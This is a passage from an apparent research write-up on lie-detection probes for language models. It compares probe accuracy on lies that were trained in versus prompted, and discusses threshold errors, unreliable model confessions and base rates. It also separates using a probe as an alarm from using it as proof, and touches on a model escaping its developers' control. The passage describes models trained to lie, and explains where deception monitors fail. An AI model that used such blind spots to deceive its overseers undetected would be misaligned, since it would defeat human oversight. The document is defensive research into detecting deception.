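|---|---|---|---|---|
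| Probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the decline comes from badly placed thresholds. If the scores for each class are bell-shaped and equally spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. With a different threshold, the first probe could therefore have done much better than 0.52, though still far worse than on prompted lies. The two probes ranked the trained lies equally well, so the second may have scored higher more because of its threshold than because it had better information.

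The probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen 3.5 the system prompt about the user's gender, the first probe was also at chance, so it could not detect this kind of lie even without the training. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the untrained model, which suggests that the training had made the lies harder for it to detect.

A language model that read both the reasoning and the answers did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues describe the underlying problem as circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires detecting a lie, so a test can include only lies that some method can detect. Lies that are better hidden may be harder for probes to detect too. However,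 some labels may be wrong despite the checks, which would make a good detector look worse than it is.

A model's confessions are unreliable labels for validating a probe, because they can be false. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B admitted to hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

### Alarm and proof

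The eight controls would discard some real lies. If a lie showed in the model's output scores as well as in its activations, the auditor would attribute it to a misplaced threshold. A model that lies only under one wording of a question would fail the paraphrase test. If each of the four steps in the invented audit kept 80% of the genuine conflicts, 41% would survive all four, so an excess of 7 would correspond to about 17 among the original 220. The 205 discarded disagreements are therefore not evidence that the model was honest.

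Whether this loss matters depends on whether the probe is used to flag cases for someone to examine or as proof of what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues make a similar distinction between a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, and a strong hope, that they will justify confident claims about beliefs.

A probe's error rates can be low enough to help select responses for review but too high to prove that a flagged response is a lie. The developers of the first probe in the table had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies in a role-play test while flagging 1% of honest responses. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%. Suppose it performed equally well on 100,000 responses, of which 100 were lies. It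 would flag 73 lies and 999 honest responses. A reviewer could find almost three quarters of the lies by reading about 1% of the responses, but roughly 93% of the flagged responses would be honest.

If the auditor in the example needed only an alarm, they could stop after the confidence filter and examine all 90 items. It would hardly matter whether the probe detected false belief or some other sign of misconduct, as long as it found cases worth examining. The probe would still need to be tested on new kinds of cases and against simpler detectors. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies produced by open models. On unfamiliar kinds of cases, the trained detectors barely beat detectors that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often did better.

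Proof requires much stronger evidence. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has the goal of escaping its developers' control. Even on prompted lies, the best single-layer detector for GLM 5.1, one of the strongest models they tested, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91, which they consider too low for such a claim. If a probe doesn't flag an answer, that is also poor evidence of honesty when the probe misses many trained lies.

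An alarm can justify steps that take little effort, such as asking the model again in another context or reading its reasoning. Smith and colleagues argue that disruptive steps, such as pausing a deployment, need a detector that researchers have shown to work on strategic deception, especially when there is no clear behavioural evidence. Passing the eight controls would not by itself show that a detector works on strategic deception.
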